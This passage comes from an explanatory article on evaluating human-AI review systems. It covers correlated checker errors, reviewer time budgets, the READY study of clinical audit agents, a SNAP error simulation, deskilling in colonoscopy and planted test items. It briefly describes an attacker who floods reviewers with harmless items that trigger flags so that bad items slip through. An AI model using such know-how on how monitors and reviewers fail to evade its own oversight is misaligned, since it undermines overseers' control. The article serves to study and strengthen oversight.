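where $\phi$ is the phi coefficient between their errors on bad items. The same formula works for good items, with false positive rates in place of true positive rates. With a phi of 0.5 on both kinds of item, the results would be:

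| Rule | Bad items caught | Good items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Either, independent errors | 98 | 683 |
| Either, phi of 0.5 | 92 | 532 |
| Both, independent errors | 72 | 10 |
| Both, phi of 0.5 | 78 | 161 |

The "either" rule misses more bad items when the checkers' misses are correlated, and the "both" rule raises more false alarms when their false alarms are correlated. Even a phi of 0.1 on good items would raise false alarms under the "both" rule from 10 to about 40. An organisation that adds a second checker to get rid of false alarms therefore needs to measure this correlation, even if it is small.

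### Reviewing time sets the threshold

When a person has to read every flag, the tool's threshold depends on how many flags people have time for. With $N$ items a day and a base rate $b$, the threshold has to satisfy

$$N\,[\,T\,b + F\,(1-b)\,] \le \text{number of items people can read in a day}$$

Suppose the 10,000 items arrive every day, and reviewers have ten hours in total to read them. At two minutes per item, they can read 300, but the tool flags 585. If they read a random 300 of those flags, they will see about 46 bad items and confirm 37. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers the tool's true positive rate to 82% and its false positive rate to 2%. The tool then flags 280 items, so reviewers can read them all and confirm about 66 bad ones. The whole system catches more bad items with the stricter threshold, even though the tool itself misses more of them.

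Reading the flags in order of score has much the same effect, because the reviewers stop when their time runs out. They could also review all 585 flags by spending about a minute on each. Whether that works depends on how accurate they are at that speed, so the evaluator should measure accuracy at the pace reviewers will work in practice.

### What each part adds

Removing one part of a system and rerunning the test shows what that part contributes. In the tool-first arrangement, the tool without the person makes 90 catches and 495 false alarms. The person corrects 485 of those false alarms and introduces 18 misses. These counts resemble the opportunity and risk from separate judgments, but they come from the working arrangement. Labour costs aside, the person's contribution is worthwhile unless a miss does more than about 27 times as much harm as a false alarm. The arbitrators in the British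 breast screening study correctly dismissed about 25 of the AI's flags for every one they dismissed wrongly.

The tool's contribution depends on how much time the person has. If the person could read all 10,000 items, removing the tool would raise catches from 72 to 80. If the person had time for only 585 items, picked at random, removing it would cut catches from 72 to about five. A test that gives people unlimited time would therefore badly underrate the tool when time is limited in practice, as with the company that could read only 1% of its agents' runs.

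Evaluators can get some of these counts more easily from the system's logs, which record which flags the person dismissed. But the logs don't record how people would have behaved without the tool, and reviewers may look harder when they know that nothing else is checking.

Removing one part at a time can also mislead evaluators when two parts do the same job. If two monitors catch the same 30 bad items, removing either one changes nothing. An evaluator might conclude that both are useless, even though removing both would let all 30 through.

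### READY: reliability, review and cost

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, applied a procedure of this kind to AI agents that audit patient records. READY is a framework from the AI data company Scale AI for deciding whether an agent is reliable enough to deploy, and how much human review it would need. In its case study, 16 AI systems answered questions about 750 cases, such as whether an intensive-care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence. Verdicts above a confidence threshold would stand, and a person would review the rest. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

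$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,h$$

where $c$ is the share of verdicts accepted without review, $a$ is the accuracy of those verdicts, and $h$ is the share of reviewed cases that the person gets right. The average cost per case is the cost of running the agent plus $(1-c)$ times the cost of a review.

The researchers used half the cases to choose the threshold that needed the least review, then tested it on the other half without changing it. An arrangement qualified only if the lower confidence bound on its reliability reached the target, which was 76% in the main comparison. GLM-5.2 had an estimated reliability of 76.2% but failed because its lower bound was 72.5%. Some thresholds could look good by luck, so the researchers required an extra five points of reliability when choosing them. Across the range of targets they tried, 95% of the arrangements qualified with this margin and 46% qualified without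 it.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate by themselves, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases to qualify, compared with 29.6% for Sonnet 5. Chatrath and colleagues attribute this to Sonnet 5's more informative confidence scores, which had an AUC of 0.68 for distinguishing its right verdicts from its wrong ones, compared with 0.60 for GPT-5.4.

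That is probably part of the explanation, but comparisons at a single target are noisy. Systems tend to report only a few round confidence values, which limits the available thresholds. Qwen-3.7-Plus had better confidence scores than the equally accurate MiniMax-M3, yet it needed almost twice as much review at this target. Its nearest available threshold was much stricter than necessary.

The case study's main weakness is that nobody reviewed the cases. The researchers assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, whichever cases they received. But cases that confuse an agent may be hard for people too, as they were in several of the routing experiments. The researchers also report how accurate reviewers would have to be for each arrangement to qualify: 68% for Sonnet 5, 81% for GPT-5.4 and 89% for GPT-5.6-Luna. An organisation can therefore measure its own reviewers' accuracy and see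 which arrangements would qualify.

If the 90% assumption is right, people who reviewed every case would be more reliable than any of these arrangements. The arrangement with Sonnet 5 had an estimated reliability of 85.6%, roughly four points lower, but it avoids about 70% of the reviews. A hospital would need to decide whether avoiding those reviews justifies the lower reliability, and passing a 76% target doesn't settle that question.

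### A simulation of food-aid reviews

Limited staff time is also the central problem in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026). SNAP is the main US food-aid programme. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the benefits if over- and underpayments reach 6% of the total. One way to reduce these errors is to have experienced staff check cases before the money goes out, but they don't have time to check them all.

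The simulation compares three ways to direct staff's work. A risk model ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error, without showing where it is. An AI tool flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a payslip, but it can't detect a job the applicant never mentioned. In the combined approach, staff check the AI's flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the unflagged cases in order of risk.

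Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, the combined approach brought 26 below the threshold, risk scores alone brought 25 and AI flags alone brought 19. Where the combined approach and risk scores alone both succeeded, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much staff time. Results varied widely between states. In California, AI flags alone reached the target quickly, but in Massachusetts the state was still above the target after the tool had found all the errors it could detect.

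These results depend on assumptions about an AI tool that nobody has yet tested on real case files. Chohlas-Wood assumes that it flags 80% of the errors visible in the file and that 80% of its flags are right. Checking a flag takes five minutes and has an 80% chance of fixing a real error. An ordinary check of one part of a case, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance. Much of the AI's cost advantage therefore comes from these assumptions. The cost estimates also exclude developing and installing the tools.

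The simulation still helps identify which assumptions matter. When Chohlas-Wood changed the assumptions one at a time, the combined approach remained cheaper than risk scores alone in most jurisdictions, although several assumptions could be wrong at once. AI flags alone could bring 14 jurisdictions below 6% under one assumption about which kinds of error the AI can detect, and 27 under another. A pilot should therefore first measure which kinds of error the AI detects, along with how quickly and accurately staff resolve flags in their normal work. Chohlas-Wood also wants evaluators to measure delays, paperwork and access to the correct benefits, because wrong flags could hold up payments to people who need them.

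The drop from 26 jurisdictions to 19 can't be attributed to the risk scores alone, because the AI-only approach also leaves out the ordinary searches of unflagged cases, which can find errors the AI misses. To isolate the risk scores, an evaluator would keep those searches and put the cases in random order.

### Why one test is not enough

A combined system can pass a careful test and then get worse because the people in it change. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot polyps. The AI was on or off depending on the date, so the researchers could see how the doctors did without it. In the three months or so before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies.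 In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in colonoscopies they did without AI.

The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures nearly doubled. Adjusting for patients' age and sex didn't remove the drop, but a heavier workload or other differences between patients could explain some of it. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start also fell the most, which may partly reflect a return to their usual level after a few unusually good months. The detection rate for advanced adenomas didn't change.

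If the loss of skill is real, it also affects how to interpret ordinary trials. After AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies they did with it. A trial comparing AI and non-AI days in that period would have shown a 2.9-point advantage for AI, even though the rate with AI was 3.1 points lower than the unaided rate before AI was introduced. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, but Budzyń and colleagues are right that the "unaided" group in a trial may no longer represent doctors who have never used the tool.

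Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before and 27.2% after. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and were at 36.3% afterwards, but their apparent gain over the starting rate almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had performed each colonoscopy. The result for experienced doctors is imprecise and is compatible with a fall to about 23%.

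The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. That would be more reassuring for doctors who give up the tool than for an organisation that uses it every day and expects staff to cope when it fails.

Inputs change as well. *Augmentation or erosion* mentions a sepsis prediction model, already in clinical use, that had an AUC of only 0.63 in external validation. Attackers also adapt, and they can target the reviewers as well as the tool. In the example where people can read 300 of the day's items, an attacker could submit 300 harmless items designed to trigger the tool. This would raise the number of flags from 280 to 580, and reviewers who picked flags at random would read only about half of the bad items among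 them.

### Checks while the system runs

Airports routinely measure whether security officers still notice rare threats. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. Officers get feedback on each inserted image, which real threats are too rare to provide, and the airport records how many they catch. Under EU rules, officers who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

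Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, examined X-ray images with projected threats at one European airport, where officers caught 88% of the threats. Fifty-one officers rated a sample of the images and judged that about 34% contained a visible fault or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If officers caught all the threats in those unrealistic images, they caught only about 82% of the threats in the realistic ones. These problems affected 65% of images with threats projected onto loose items in trays but 8% of those with threats projected into bags, so airports can fix much of the problem by changing where the software places threats.

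Planting test items also works for other oversight tasks, provided the items can do no harm if everyone misses them. Planting an item before the tool screens it tests the whole system, while adding one to the flagged items tests the reviewers. The evaluator needs to plant enough items to detect a change in the catch rate. If reviewers catch 45 of 50, their true rate could be from about 78% to 97%.

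A second reviewer who doesn't know what the tool or the first reviewer decided should check a sample of the items that the system passed. This can reveal kinds of harm that nobody thought to plant. The sample should also include some flagged items so that the second reviewer doesn't assume everything in it is harmless.

Choosing the sample well saves a lot of work. In the original tool-first example, the system misses 28 bad items. Eighteen are among the 503 flags that the person dismissed, and ten are among the 9,415 items that the tool never flagged. A second reviewer could find most of the 18 by reading all the dismissed flags. A random sample of 500 unflagged items would have only about a 42% chance of containing a bad one, and finding none would still be compatible with more than 50 misses among the unflagged items. Reviewers therefore need to build up samples of unflagged items over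 weeks or months, and to sample more heavily where a miss would do the most damage.

Testing people repeatedly without the tool shows whether they are losing skill. The first test has to happen before the tool is introduced, because nobody can measure the original baseline afterwards. Introducing the tool to randomly chosen teams at different times would also help, since teams still waiting for it would show how much performance was changing for other reasons. The Polish study lacked this comparison. Each retest should use new items of similar difficulty and record which items people miss as well as how many. Reviewers whose average score hasn't changed may have started to miss the same items as the tool, which makes them less useful as second checkers.

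Chatrath and colleagues recommend running the agent again after any material change to the model, its tools or the kinds of case it handles. If only the target or the cost of a review changes, the organisation can recalculate from its existing results. If the reviewers change, the tool's old results still stand, but the organisation needs to measure the accuracy of human review again.
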